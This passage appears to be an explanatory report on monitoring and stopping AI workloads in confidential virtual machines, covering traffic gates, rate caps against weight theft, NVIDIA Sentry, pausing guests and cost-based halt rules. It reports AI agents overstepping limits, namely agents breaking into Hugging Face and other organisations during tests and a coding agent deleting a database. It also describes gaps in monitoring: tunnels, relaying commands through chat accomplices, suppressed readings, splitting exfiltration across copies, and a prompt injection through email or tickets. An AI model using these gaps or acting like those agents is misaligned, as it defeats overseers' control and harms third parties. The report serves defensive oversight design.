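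A filter good enough to judge text is usually a model itself, and far too large for a small inspector at the top privilege level. *Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents* (Nono and Kourai, 2025) describes a design that could help. A small program in the guest sends requested memory pages, encrypted, to a second confidential virtual machine. The complex detection software runs there, so a bug in it doesn't give an attacker control of the guest. A safety filter could run in the second machine too, but the workload owner and the users would have to trust that machine with readable text.

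The privacy rules of such a service limit what the filter may report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that users be able to confirm that the service uses their data only for essential inference purposes and doesn't save or log it in a way that allows later access. Under this recommendation, a filter could block a reply and then delete it, but could send the flagged conversation to a human reviewer only if the user had agreed to it.

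The operator might instead receive a daily count of blocked replies. For a million replies, the count can reveal at most about 20 bits of information, and it could alert the operator to a sudden rise in attempted misuse. But it wouldn't identify the user responsible, who could keep rephrasing a request until the filter let it through. A flag on each account would let the operator suspend that user, but it would also reveal something about every customer, including those the filter had flagged by mistake.

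## Can harm be limited by controlling traffic?

The cloud company can also limit what the tenant's guest can reach. Unlike a safety filter, this doesn't require recognising harmful text. Everything the guest sends over the network, writes to a disk or does through another device goes through equipment that the company runs. The company can put a gate there that passes, slows or blocks traffic without reading the guest's memory. Forough and colleagues describe tool calls as the main way AI agents affect the real world, and the tenant's support agent makes most of its calls over the network.

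The tenant will normally encrypt this traffic too. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that the hardware's protection doesn't cover network connections between applications, so the applications have to set up their own secure channels.

### What a gate can see

If the gate can read the traffic, it can let the agent read a database but block a command to delete it. With end-to-end encryption, only the guest and the server at the other end have the keys, so the gate can detect only where the data is going, how much there is and when it moves.

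Encryption can hide a packet's destination as well as its contents. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.2.0* describes two ways of encrypting network packets with the IPsec standard. Transport mode encrypts the contents and leaves the address readable. Tunnel mode also encrypts the address and sends the packet through a tunnel, so only the address of the tunnel's end can be read at a gate along the way. A company that relies on destinations to control traffic therefore has to block tunnels it hasn't approved, which is difficult when a tunnel imitates ordinary web traffic.

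The volume and timing of traffic can still reveal some kinds of misuse. An agent that scans someone else's network typically makes many brief connections to many addresses, and encryption doesn't hide that pattern. A chat service mostly sends data in response to requests, so a steady outward flow when few requests are arriving would be a reason to investigate.

| Control | If the gate can read the traffic | If the traffic is encrypted end to end | What still gets through |
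|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Limits destinations and commands | Limits destinations | Harm done to or through a permitted server |
| Rate cap | Can set a separate limit for each kind of content | Limits total volume | Anything small |
| Delayed release | A reviewer can read the message first | Gives other alarms time to arrive | Harm that nobody recognises in time |

### Choosing the permitted destinations

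An allow-list specifies the servers a guest may contact, and the gate drops traffic to any others. For a simple chat service the list could be almost empty, because the guest answers connections from users and rarely needs to open one. The support agent needs to contact the ticket system, a search engine and the customers' servers it repairs.

Web search makes it hard to keep the list of permitted sites short, because the agent also has to open the pages it finds. The company could permit a single service that retrieves pages for the agent and never submits forms. But even a request for a page can carry data out, since the agent can add a password to the end of the page's address and whoever runs the site will receive it.

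A permitted server can also pass data on. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Similar instructions in a support ticket could make the agent leak data in its reply, using only the ticket system. The customers' servers are a bigger problem because the agent's job is to run commands on them, and harmful commands look like repairs in encrypted traffic.

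Storage needs the same treatment, because if the guest can write to a shared disk, another machine with a freer internet connection can read what it wrote and send it on. WWT, a technology reseller, describes an NVIDIA service called DOCA Vault that is meant to let only authorised workloads and agents access particular files. The company running the guest can also make the disk that holds the model read-only, limit how much the guest writes elsewhere, and treat every backup of the guest's disks as outgoing data. It can also decline to attach any device the guest doesn't need. Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for dangerous AI, would send all of the guest's contact with the outside world through controlled ports.

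### How long would it take to steal the weights?

A rate cap limits how much data leaves per second, whatever the data is. It works best against the theft of something large. Sending *S* bytes through a cap of *R* bits per second takes

*t* = 8*S* / *R*

A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it over a connection capped at 1 megabit per second would take about 93 days. An uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it in about 13 minutes.

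A thief can cut the 93 days to 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits, which makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. If ten guests hold copies of the model and each has its own cap, each can send a tenth of the smaller file, and the theft takes just over two days. The cap should therefore cover all copies together. A thief who used only a tenth of the cap to avoid attention would need two and a half years to send the full terabyte.

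The cap also has to leave room for the service's normal output. Suppose 1,000 users are reading replies at once, each at 50 tokens per second, and a token takes about 4 bytes. The text alone needs

1,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1.6 million bits per second

This is already more than the cap allows. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and formatting and encryption could increase each one to perhaps 200 bytes. The same conversations would then need 80 megabits per second, and a cap that high would allow the terabyte to be sent out in 28 hours. The tenant could send the text in larger pieces, which would allow a much lower cap but make the replies appear less smoothly. A service that generates images or video could not reduce its traffic as much.

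Because the gate cannot distinguish encrypted replies from encrypted weights, a dishonest guest could use the entire cap for weights. A separate allowance for each user would help, since data sent to honest users doesn't reach the thief. If each request allowed 4 kilobytes, enough for a reply of about 1,000 tokens, the thief's accomplices would need 250 million requests to collect a terabyte. But the company can set such an allowance only if it can tell users apart. It can't do so if the tenant routes them all through its own server, because all the traffic from the gate then goes to a single destination.

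The cloud company can cap traffic to protect a model's weights or a large customer database, but no useful cap can stop a short message. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-byte command passes in less than a thousandth of a second, and a 256-bit encryption key passes even faster. An agent needs to send very little data to break into another network. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, which a cap would not have prevented. A cap also wouldn't keep a model from giving someone a page of instructions for an attack.

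### Holding messages back

The gate can also delay outgoing data, which gives the company time to find a problem and discard the data before it leaves the building. If a reviewer can read the data, they can check it during the delay. If it is encrypted, the delay helps only when evidence can arrive from elsewhere, such as an alarm from the power monitor or a failed report from an inspector in the guest.

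Delaying output takes little storage, since a full day of it at 1 megabit per second is only 10.8 gigabytes. But most services are useless if their output arrives late. A tenant who summarises documents overnight might accept an hour's delay, but a chat user would not.

Even a short delay makes it harder to attack another network, because an intruder usually has to see the result of one command before choosing the next. If a break-in takes 200 exchanges and the gate holds each outgoing message for a minute, the attack lasts at least three hours and 20 minutes. The delay would also slow the agent's legitimate repairs, so the company might apply it only to servers the agent has never contacted.

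### Reading the tool calls but not the prompts

The company could distinguish a repair from an attack much better if it could read the agent's commands, and it wouldn't need to read users' conversations to do so. The guest can keep separate routes for users and tools. The gate forwards the users' connections unread. The agent's tool calls go to a gateway that decrypts each call, checks it against a policy, and sends it on over a new encrypted connection.

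A gateway can read the agent's traffic to its tools only if the tenant cooperates. Web encryption (TLS) is designed to detect interception, so the tenant has to configure the agent to accept the gateway's certificate in place of the outside server's. The company can require this by blocking every other route to the tools. It should not intercept users' connections in the same way, because a user's software expects the encryption key named in the guest's attestation report, and a gateway that substituted its own key would look like an attacker.

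If the calls are readable, the policy can be quite specific. It might let the agent restart a program on a customer's server but not connect from there to a third machine. The gateway could also hold the passwords and add them to approved calls, so the agent would have none to leak. A long script would still be hard to check if its effect depends on what it finds when it runs.

The two routes don't cleanly separate private from public information. A search query may repeat what a customer wrote in a ticket, so some private text will be exposed to the gateway. The unread route also lets the agent get around the policy, because an accomplice could log in as a user, receive the agent's commands as chat replies and run them from another computer. A low allowance per user does little to prevent this, since the commands are short.

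The tenant may not want the company's staff to read even the tool calls. Forough and colleagues sketch an agent whose tool-policy checks run inside the attested guest, before any data leaves it. The company would then have to trust the tenant's code to send every call through the check. A gateway in a separate confidential virtual machine might suit both sides better, if both could verify its software and the gateway reported only which calls it had blocked. The parts for this already exist, but the combination would be new.

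Another method is to read a copy of the traffic. *Build Implementation*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the components of a system in which a virtual switch copies traffic to a separate decryptor that uses time-limited server keys. Such a system can produce a record for investigators, but the original message goes through without waiting for the decryptor. The method also requires the server's keys, so it would work better for servers that the tenant runs than for strangers' servers that the agent might attack.

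### When the hypervisor is no longer in the path

For many virtual machines, the hypervisor emulates the network card in software, so it handles every packet and can count, delay or drop it. A direct encrypted link between the virtual machine (the guest) and a device takes the hypervisor out of that path. Under an industry standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), the guest first checks the device's attestation. The two then communicate over an encrypted PCIe connection, and the device can read and write the guest's protected memory directly. Intel and AMD both have versions of this for their confidential virtual machines. It appeals to workload owners because data moves faster when it skips the staging area shared with the host.

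The hypervisor still decides which devices a guest gets and can take them away, but its software no longer handles the data. For a GPU, the company mainly loses its count of the bytes passing between the guest and the chip. For a network card, it can no longer keep its gate in the hypervisor's software. The packets still have to leave the card and travel along the company's cables, so the company can move the gate to the card itself or to the next network switch.

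That gate has to cover every cable out of the server. Large AI clusters often have a second, faster network just for traffic between GPUs, and links such as NVLink connect GPUs without using the ordinary network card. A guest that could reach another machine this way might send its data out through that machine's connection.

### NVIDIA Sentry

NVIDIA now sells a gate that runs on separate hardware, the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a programmable processor that handles a server's networking, storage and security apart from the main processor. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes security software that runs on the BlueField-4 and enforces rules on AI agents, even if an agent has taken over the host. NVIDIA announced the wider Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026 and published the details of Sentry on 21 October.

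In NVIDIA's design, the agents run on its Vera processors, and the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them and the language model. A gateway called DOCA Tower inspects traffic in both directions. According to the AI-generated summary that accompanies NVIDIA's article, Tower decrypts TLS connections and checks each request against written rules, and specialised AI models look for changes in the agent's behaviour. A second component, DOCA Argus, examines the environment the agent runs in.

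Much of this depends on being able to read the workload. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says that Argus reads selected parts of the host's memory directly from the DPU, without any software on the host. Argus would therefore probably reveal little about a confidential guest, whose memory is encrypted. Unless the tenant accepted Tower's certificate, Tower could monitor only the destinations, volume and timing of traffic. The BlueField-4 could still block traffic.

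Sentry also differs from a tool-call gateway in which traffic stays private. It inspects the messages between agent and model, including the prompts. If the tenant's agent and model share one guest on one server, as in the support example, those messages never reach the network, and Sentry would be able to inspect only what the guest sends outside.

NVIDIA's performance claims are hard to assess. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), the company claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary, and that running Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase agent capacity by up to 20 per cent. In *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, NVIDIA also claims that its DOCA software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods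 that also install nothing on the host. NVIDIA's DOCA product page includes no test results for Sentry, and no independent test seems to have been published.

*Neue Hardware-Sicherheit soll KI-Agenten kontrollieren*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, uses the milliseconds figure for how quickly Sentry enforces its rules once it has found a violation. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted activity, which depends on how the operator configures the rules and on whether the monitoring recognises bad behaviour. If Sentry misclassified a harmful command as a repair, the command would pass, however fast the chip can block traffic.

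The cloud company could use Sentry on its own servers without much concern about who controls it, because the operator writes the rules. The operator's control is the weak point for a treaty inspector, who would need proof of which rules the BlueField-4 was enforcing and would have to check that no other cable left the server.

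## How is an encrypted workload stopped, and what does stopping cost?

Suppose the tenant's support agent starts probing a stranger's network, and the cloud company decides to stop it. The company can stop an encrypted workload because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a workload will keep running. Preserving the evidence is harder, because the guest's memory may hold the only record of why the agent attacked, and several of the obvious ways to stop a guest destroy that record.

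### Pausing, disconnecting and ending a guest

The mildest option is to pause the guest. The hypervisor has to restart the guest after every exit, millions of times a second according to Asad and colleagues, so it can pause the guest by not restarting it. The guest's memory and saved registers stay in place, still encrypted, so it can later resume from the same point. A long pause may break its connections to users, because network software closes a connection when the other end stops responding.

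On AMD's chips, the hypervisor can also have the guest's key removed from the memory controller. The controller typically has room for a few hundred keys, so a server with more encrypted guests than that has to swap keys anyway. The security processor keeps the key in the guest context, an encrypted record that the hypervisor cannot read, so it can reinstall the key later.

The GPUs may keep running briefly after a pause, but this hardly matters for the support agent because it sends commands to other servers through the main processor.

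The company could instead leave the guest running and cut its network connection. This stops the attack just as quickly, but the guest will detect the disconnection, and hostile software could then erase its traces. A company that wants to keep those traces as evidence should pause the guest at the same moment.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) uses the term "decommissioning" for ending a guest. The firmware makes the guest context unusable, so the hypervisor can never run that guest again. Cutting the power does the same to every guest on the server, including those of tenants who have done nothing wrong.

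| Action | How soon it works | Can the company undo it? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | At once, for outside contact only | Yes | Everything, unless the guest erases it |
| Pause the guest | Almost at once; GPUs may finish queued commands | Yes | Main memory and registers; GPU memory until a reset |
| Take away the GPUs | Soon, for the model; other programs continue | Only by reloading the model | Main memory |
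| Reset the guest | Soon | No; a new guest starts | Encrypted disks and outside logs |
| End the guest | Soon | No | Encrypted disks and outside logs |
| Cut the server's power | At once, for all its guests | No | Encrypted disks and logs already saved |

Until recently, a reset also ended most confidential guests, because the hypervisor had to terminate them when they tried to reboot. Red Hat explains that the hypervisor emulates the hardware when a virtual machine reboots, including by resetting the processor's registers to their starting values. Under SEV-SNP and TDX, the hypervisor cannot change those registers, and nobody can change the guest's initial state after launch.

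Version 11.0 of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, gets around this by closing the old guest, opening a new one and repeating all the steps of the original launch. The host's kernel treats the two as different virtual machines. A reset can therefore remove an intruder who had taken over the guest's kernel, provided that the intruder left nothing on the disk. But the old guest's memory is lost, just as it would be if the company had ended the guest.

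Any abrupt stop also interrupts legitimate work. An agent halfway through repairing a customer's server may leave it in a worse state than before. A training run loses everything since its last checkpoint, the most recent saved copy of the model. If *N* GPUs save a checkpoint every *T* hours, a stop at a random moment wastes on average

*N* × *T* / 2 GPU-hours

Killing a workload that runs on 10,000 GPUs with hourly checkpoints loses 5,000 GPU-hours of work on average. A pause avoids most of this loss, but the hardware sits idle until the workload resumes. The company can't lend the paused guest's GPUs to another customer without wiping their memory first.

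### What a halt does to the evidence

Investigators can copy an ordinary virtual machine's memory before they stop it and study the copy later. The host of a confidential guest can copy at most ciphertext, which it has no key to read. After the company decommissions the guest, the tenant cannot read that memory either.

For the support agent, the lost memory could include the commands it was about to send, the passwords it had collected and the text that triggered its actions. If a malicious ticket hijacked the agent, the ticket is still in the ticket system, but the proof that the agent acted on it may be lost. Losing that proof also hurts an honest tenant, who can no longer show that somebody else caused the attack.

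The evidence outside the guest survives a halt. It consists of traffic records, exit codes, power readings and, if the company runs a tool-call gateway, the calls themselves. The guest's disks also survive, and the tenant can usually decrypt them. The company could therefore ask the tenant for an agent that writes every tool call to an outside log before carrying it out. The tenant could encrypt the log and leave a key with an auditor. Investigators would then lose at most the last entry in a sudden halt, as long as the attested code writes to the log first.

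An inspector inside the guest could save more. The company would cut the network, have the inspector pause the operating system and send out an encrypted copy of the memory, and then end the guest. Copying a guest with 256 gigabytes of memory would take nearly seven minutes at the speed TETD, the inspector for Intel's chips, reached in its test. That is fast enough to be practical, but both sides must have installed the inspector before the trouble began.

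### Saving a guest before ending it

AMD's firmware can save a guest without an inspector. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) notes that the hypervisor can save a guest to disk and resume it later. AMD's specification sets out how this works when the guest also has to leave the machine:

1. The hypervisor has the security processor export the guest's memory page by page. The processor encrypts each page under a second key, the offline encryption key, and creates an entry with which it can check the page when it returns.
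2. These entries fill pages of their own, which the processor exports in the same way until only one is left. The entry for that last page can go into the guest context.
3. The security processor sends the context over an encrypted channel to a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine. From then on, the original guest cannot run.

The offline key is also part of the guest context, so if the company saved the pages and then decommissioned the guest without exporting the context, nobody could decrypt the saved pages. The company also can't add a migration agent after something has gone wrong, because the guest's owner has to permit one in the launch policy and the hypervisor has to attach it at launch. The agent also appears in the guest's attestation.

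A migration agent might work as an escrow holder, a third party that keeps a key and releases it only on agreed conditions. AMD lets the agent choose where to send the context and how to protect it. An agent whose software both sides had approved could keep a stopped guest's context until the tenant and an auditor both agreed to release it. Because the context includes the offline key, the agent could probably decrypt the saved pages for the investigators. The specification does not rule this out, but nobody seems to have built such an agent.

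Intel's TDX is less helpful. It can move a guest from one machine to another, but its migration specification (Intel, 2025) requires both machines to be running during the move and lists stored snapshots as "not supported". Intel suggests that the guest could restore an image of itself, but that would rely on the software under suspicion. The programs that would use TDX's migration features are also unfinished. A draft manual for QEMU, *Add TDX documentation* (2025), listed live migration as future work. In March, Christopherson (2026) told other Linux developers not to bother reviewing a proposal for moving TDX guests within a single host, because the next version would be very different.

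IBM's mainframes come closest to what an investigator needs. Launchpad's *[22.10 FEAT] KVM* explains that dumps taken by the host used to be of little use there because only the machine's trusted firmware had the temporary key that encrypted them. According to Eiden and Hartmayer's *attestation and confidential dump* (2022), the guest's owner now puts its own key into the encrypted boot image. When the host requests a dump, the firmware supplies the guest's memory and registers in a form that only the holder of that key can read. The Linux kernel documentation's *s390 (IBM Z) Protected Virtualization dumps* warns that the registers may be incomplete if the hypervisor was helping with an instruction at that moment.

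If the owner gave an auditor a copy of its key, IBM's design would in effect be an escrow system on hardware people can buy. But the owner would have to cooperate from the start. According to IBM, the dump works only for guests enabled for it, and IBM's *Preventing SEL guest dumps* shows how an owner can turn the feature off. Large AI models also mostly run on GPU servers with AMD or Intel processors rather than IBM ones.

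| Method | State of development | Who could read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Save to disk (AMD) | In the firmware; export needs a migration agent chosen at launch | Probably the agent, but not the host |
| Stored snapshot (Intel) | Not supported | Nobody |
| Encrypted dump (IBM Z) | In use, if the owner enables it | Whoever holds the owner's key |
| Debugging access (AMD) | Available, if the owner allows it at launch | The host, at any time |
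| Inspector in the guest | Research prototypes | Whoever the inspector sends the copy to |

Debugging access would solve the problem but remove the protection, because the company could then read the guest's memory at any time, not only after an incident. None of these methods captures the GPU's memory, which the guest's own driver would have to copy separately.

### Stops that need no action by the host

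The methods described so far work only if the platform operator wants to stop the workload. A treaty inspector can't assume that, and neither can an AI developer whose model runs on somebody else's machines. They need the workload to stop by itself unless someone keeps giving it permission to run.

Withholding a model's key can't stop a copy that is already running, but an expiring licence can. It could work like this:

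1. When the guest starts, a licence server checks its attestation and gives it the model's key and a signed licence with an end time.
2. Before the licence runs out, the guest sends the server a fresh random number and asks for a renewal.
3. If nobody has withdrawn permission, the server signs a new licence that contains the number, so that the host cannot replay an old one.
4. If no renewal arrives in time, the program in the guest deletes the key and the weights from memory and stops.

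A host that cuts the connection to keep a stop order from arriving only makes the workload stop sooner.

The length of the licence involves a compromise. If a licence lasts for *L* minutes and the guest renews it every *r* minutes, a workload can run for up to *L* minutes after someone withdraws permission, and it survives any failure of the server or network shorter than

*L* − *r* minutes

With a one-hour licence renewed every ten minutes, the support agent could keep attacking for an hour, and an honest tenant could keep running through a 50-minute outage. A two-minute licence would stop the agent much sooner, but a short network fault would also shut down every honest tenant.

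The guest also needs a clock that the host can't slow down. Asad and colleagues list such a clock among the optional features of AMD's current chips. A licence could remove this need by expiring after a set amount of work, such as a million tokens, instead of a set time.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration of the idea. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an AI custodian that leases a valuable model to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers but cannot copy the weights. The custodian receives telemetry on how much the borrower uses the model and has an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The code is public.

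The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are too slow for large models. The institute says that some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. WireTap and Battering RAM have since attacked SGX, the Intel technology the demonstration relied on, using physical access to the server. A borrower has that access, and if it extracted the weights, it could run the model without the off-switch.

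In the overnight case, the roles are reversed. The tenant wrote the software, so the cloud company would have to approve the licence check and make sure the tenant couldn't bypass it. The company would gain little, since it can already shut down the guest. Wiping the guest's memory when the licence expires also destroys evidence, unless the program saves a log first.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

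A government that wanted a reliable way to stop workloads might require a shutdown mechanism in the chip itself. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators claimed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking and disabling its chips remotely. Fortune (2025) reports that they cited unnamed American AI experts and summoned the company to explain itself. American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to allow checks on their location.

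Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, replied to both sides in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber denied that NVIDIA's GPUs contain kill switches and argued that they never should, because a switch built into the hardware is a permanent flaw that the user cannot control and that anyone who discovers how it works can exploit. Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found weaknesses. NVIDIA's GPUs also run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, where a sudden shutdown could kill people.

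TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that Reber distinguishes hidden hardware controls from remote controls he accepts, such as "find my phone" or remote wiping, which the owner knows about and operates. An expiring licence that both parties agreed to, in code that both can check, seems closer to remote wiping. The borrower in the demonstration knows about the off-switch before accepting the model.

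But part of the objection also applies to licences. A licence server is a single point of failure. An attacker who disabled it could stop every dependent workload, and one who stole its signing key could keep a forbidden workload running. Using several independent servers would make an outage less likely, and if two of three had to sign each renewal, one stolen key would not be enough to renew a licence. Key escrow has a similar weakness, because the holder's collection of keys is an attractive target.

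Supporters of the Chip Security Act replied that NVIDIA was attacking something they had not proposed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions. The clause answers NVIDIA's objection to the bill but doesn't settle whether a hardware switch could ever be safe.

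Since then, tracking chips has gained more support than switching them off. By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Later that year, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that NVIDIA would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-location technology. Knowing where chips are might help an inspector complete a list of GPUs, but it doesn't stop the workloads running on them.

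### When copies run elsewhere

Ending the support agent's guest stops only one copy of the agent. Cloud software often restarts failed guests automatically, so a replacement might be running within minutes. The tenant might also have copies with another cloud company, and the agent might have started programs on the servers it broke into.

Missing even one copy can be enough for the workload to continue. If a supervisor finds and stops each of *n* copies with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, it stops all of them with probability

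*p*^*n*

At 99 per cent for each copy, the chance of stopping all of 100 copies is only about 37 per cent.

The company would therefore do best to turn off automatic restarts and ask the model's provider to disable the key before it acts on any guest, and then to cut the network of all the tenant's guests at once. Otherwise the first halt could warn the remaining copies. An expiring licence also stops copies that nobody has found, on any company's servers, but only if the weights never leave the protected area. A tenant with its own readable copy of the weights can run them with software that doesn't require a licence.

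### How long the stops of 2026 took

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so stopping a single machine would have achieved little. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

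The pauses that followed lasted much longer than the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the discovery.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own case. At the end of July, it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

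In both cases, the company that had to stop the agents was also running them, so it needed nobody's consent. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could also read the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had written to one another. If the agents had run in confidential guests whose owner refused to help, the investigators could have examined the traffic records and the damage at Hugging Face, but not the messages.

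## When should the supervisor halt, continue or escalate?

Halting the support agent's guest can waste legitimate work and destroy evidence, but leaving it running can let an attack continue. Suppose the readings from the tenant's GPUs stop arriving. The cloud company can halt the guest, let it continue, or escalate, which means restricting the guest while someone with more information or authority decides. The best choice depends partly on why the readings stopped.

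### Three causes of blindness

Sometimes a supervisor can't see a workload simply because the owner chose to encrypt it. This encryption starts at launch, hides only what the hardware is designed to hide, and appears in the attestation. Choosing it is weak evidence of misuse. If 18 per cent of honest tenants used it, as in the survey that Forough and colleagues cite, and every dishonest tenant used it, the choice would multiply the odds of misuse by 5.6. If half of honest tenants used it, the odds would at most double.

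The company may still have reason to refuse such a workload if the workload could do more harm than the outside controls can contain. It can decide this before launch, when refusing would not interrupt any running work.

A fault is an unintended loss of monitoring, such as when a meter breaks or a driver crashes. Faults tend to show a pattern linked to the equipment. Neighbouring guests on the same switch lose their readings too, or the trouble starts right after an update, and replacing a part ends it. A fault doesn't make the tenant more suspect, but the company would miss any misuse that began during it, so the case for halting grows with the length of the outage.

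Hostile software in a confidential guest can also deliberately withhold the GPU's readings or suppress an inspector's messages. It can't switch off the company's own power meter, so if only the signals under the guest's control disappear while the meter shows the GPUs at full power, the cause probably lies in the guest. Deliberate interference is more likely if the readings disappear whenever the agent contacts a new server. Such interference is itself a reason to halt, because it would serve little purpose in a legitimate workload.

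| Cause | Evidence for it | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy by design | Present since launch, attested, limited to what the hardware hides | The possible harm exceeds what outside controls can contain |
| Fault | Neighbours affected, recent update or equipment failure, ends after a repair | The outage is long enough for serious harm |
| Deliberate act | Only signals the guest controls, coincides with sensitive activity, returns after a repair | Misuse has become more likely |

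None of this evidence is conclusive. An accidental driver crash also affects a single guest, and an attacker could disable a shared switch to hide among the other tenants. If 200 guests lose their readings in the same second, the company should first check the switch they share, and then whether one of the tenants caused it to fail. A treaty inspector has a harder task, because the platform operator can pass off a deliberate act as a broken meter.

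### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that the workload is harmful, given everything the company knows. Letting a harmful workload run loses *H*, and halting a harmless one loses *L*. The expected costs are

Continue: *pH*
Halt: (1 − *p*)*L*

Halting costs less when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

The rule applies a general principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that the best option has the lowest expected loss, even if choosing it means acting as if the less likely possibility were true. A company may therefore be right to halt a workload that is probably harmless.

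The following figures are invented for illustration. One tenant in 10,000 is misusing its agent. On any given night, an honest tenant's readings fail 1 per cent of the time and a dishonest tenant's fail half the time, so lost readings are 50 times likelier if the workload is harmful. *H* is $5 million and *L* is $50,000. After the readings stop,

*p* = (0.5 × 0.0001) / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.5%

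The threshold is 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1 per cent, so the company should not halt. The expected cost is about $24,900 if it continues and about $49,800 if it halts.

Of the 10,000 tenants, about 100 honest ones lose their readings each night, and the one dishonest tenant loses its readings every other night. Halting every affected guest would cost about $5 million a night in lost honest work and prevent an average of $2.5 million in harm.

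The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Share of tenants misusing agents | *H* | *p* after readings stop | Threshold | Cost of continuing | Cost of halting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | 0.5% | 1% | $24,900 | $49,800 | Continue |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | 0.5% | 0.1% | $248,800 | $49,800 | Halt |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | 4.8% | 1% | $238,300 | $47,600 | Halt |
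| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | 0.05% | 1% | $2,500 | $50,000 | Continue |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | 0.5% | 9.1% | $2,500 | $49,800 | Continue |

With the original share of misuse, the answer reverses when *H* exceeds about $10 million. Nobody has published the share of confidential workloads that are harmful, and estimates of *H* for an AI agent could easily differ by a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore most useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on.

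Signals that fail together may share one cause, as with several missing inspector reports in a row, so losing a second signal on the same night may add almost nothing to *p*.

The company and society may also disagree about the threshold, which is one reason it matters who decides. Most of the harm from an attack on a stranger's network falls on the stranger. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of *H*, its threshold is 9.1 per cent, and it will leave workloads running that it ought to stop. If its contracts make tenants bear the cost of mistaken halts, it has an incentive to halt workloads that it ought to leave running.

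The rule assumes that a halt prevents all the harm. If copies of the agent elsewhere would do half of it anyway, the halt prevents only *H*/2, and the threshold nearly doubles to 2 per cent.

Using a single value for *H* can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. *The threshold model revisited*, a paper on the same rule in medicine, includes the case in which the probability of a disease and the value of each outcome are not independent. For the supervisor, different kinds of misuse have different probabilities and costs, so it is safer to multiply each kind's probability by its cost and add the results. For example, a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss adds $5,000 to the expected cost of continuing, while a 0.01 per cent chance of a $500 million loss adds $50,000, which is enough to make halting cheaper.

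### When a review is worth its price

The company could also pay for more information. A review might mean telephoning the tenant, installing a second meter or comparing the night's traffic with the declared work. Suppose it costs $2,000 and settles the matter with probability *q*. If it finds harm, it stops it before any damage is done, and if it settles nothing, the guest carries on. The review then saves *q* × $24,900 on average, so it pays if

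*q* > 2,000 / 24,900 ≈ 8%

A review can therefore be worth its cost even if it usually fails to settle the matter. If the company pauses the guest during the review and the pause costs an honest tenant $1,000, the review has to settle the matter about 12 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. In the rows of the table where halting is cheaper, the review is valuable because it can spare honest tenants from being halted, and it only has to settle the matter about 4 per cent of the time. In the rows where continuing costs only $2,500, it has to do so about 80 per cent of the time.

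Doctors make a similar choice when a test could help them decide whether to treat a patient. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a model that Pauker and colleagues described in 1980. In this model, a doctor neither tests nor treats when the probability of disease is below a test threshold, treats without testing when it is above a treatment threshold, and tests before deciding when it is in between.

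Real tests make mistakes, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to include their accuracy when calculating the thresholds. Applied to the cloud company, suppose a $2,000 review catches 90 per cent of harmful workloads and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the company acts on the result, the expected cost is

2,000 + 0.1*pH* + 0.01(1 − *p*)*L*

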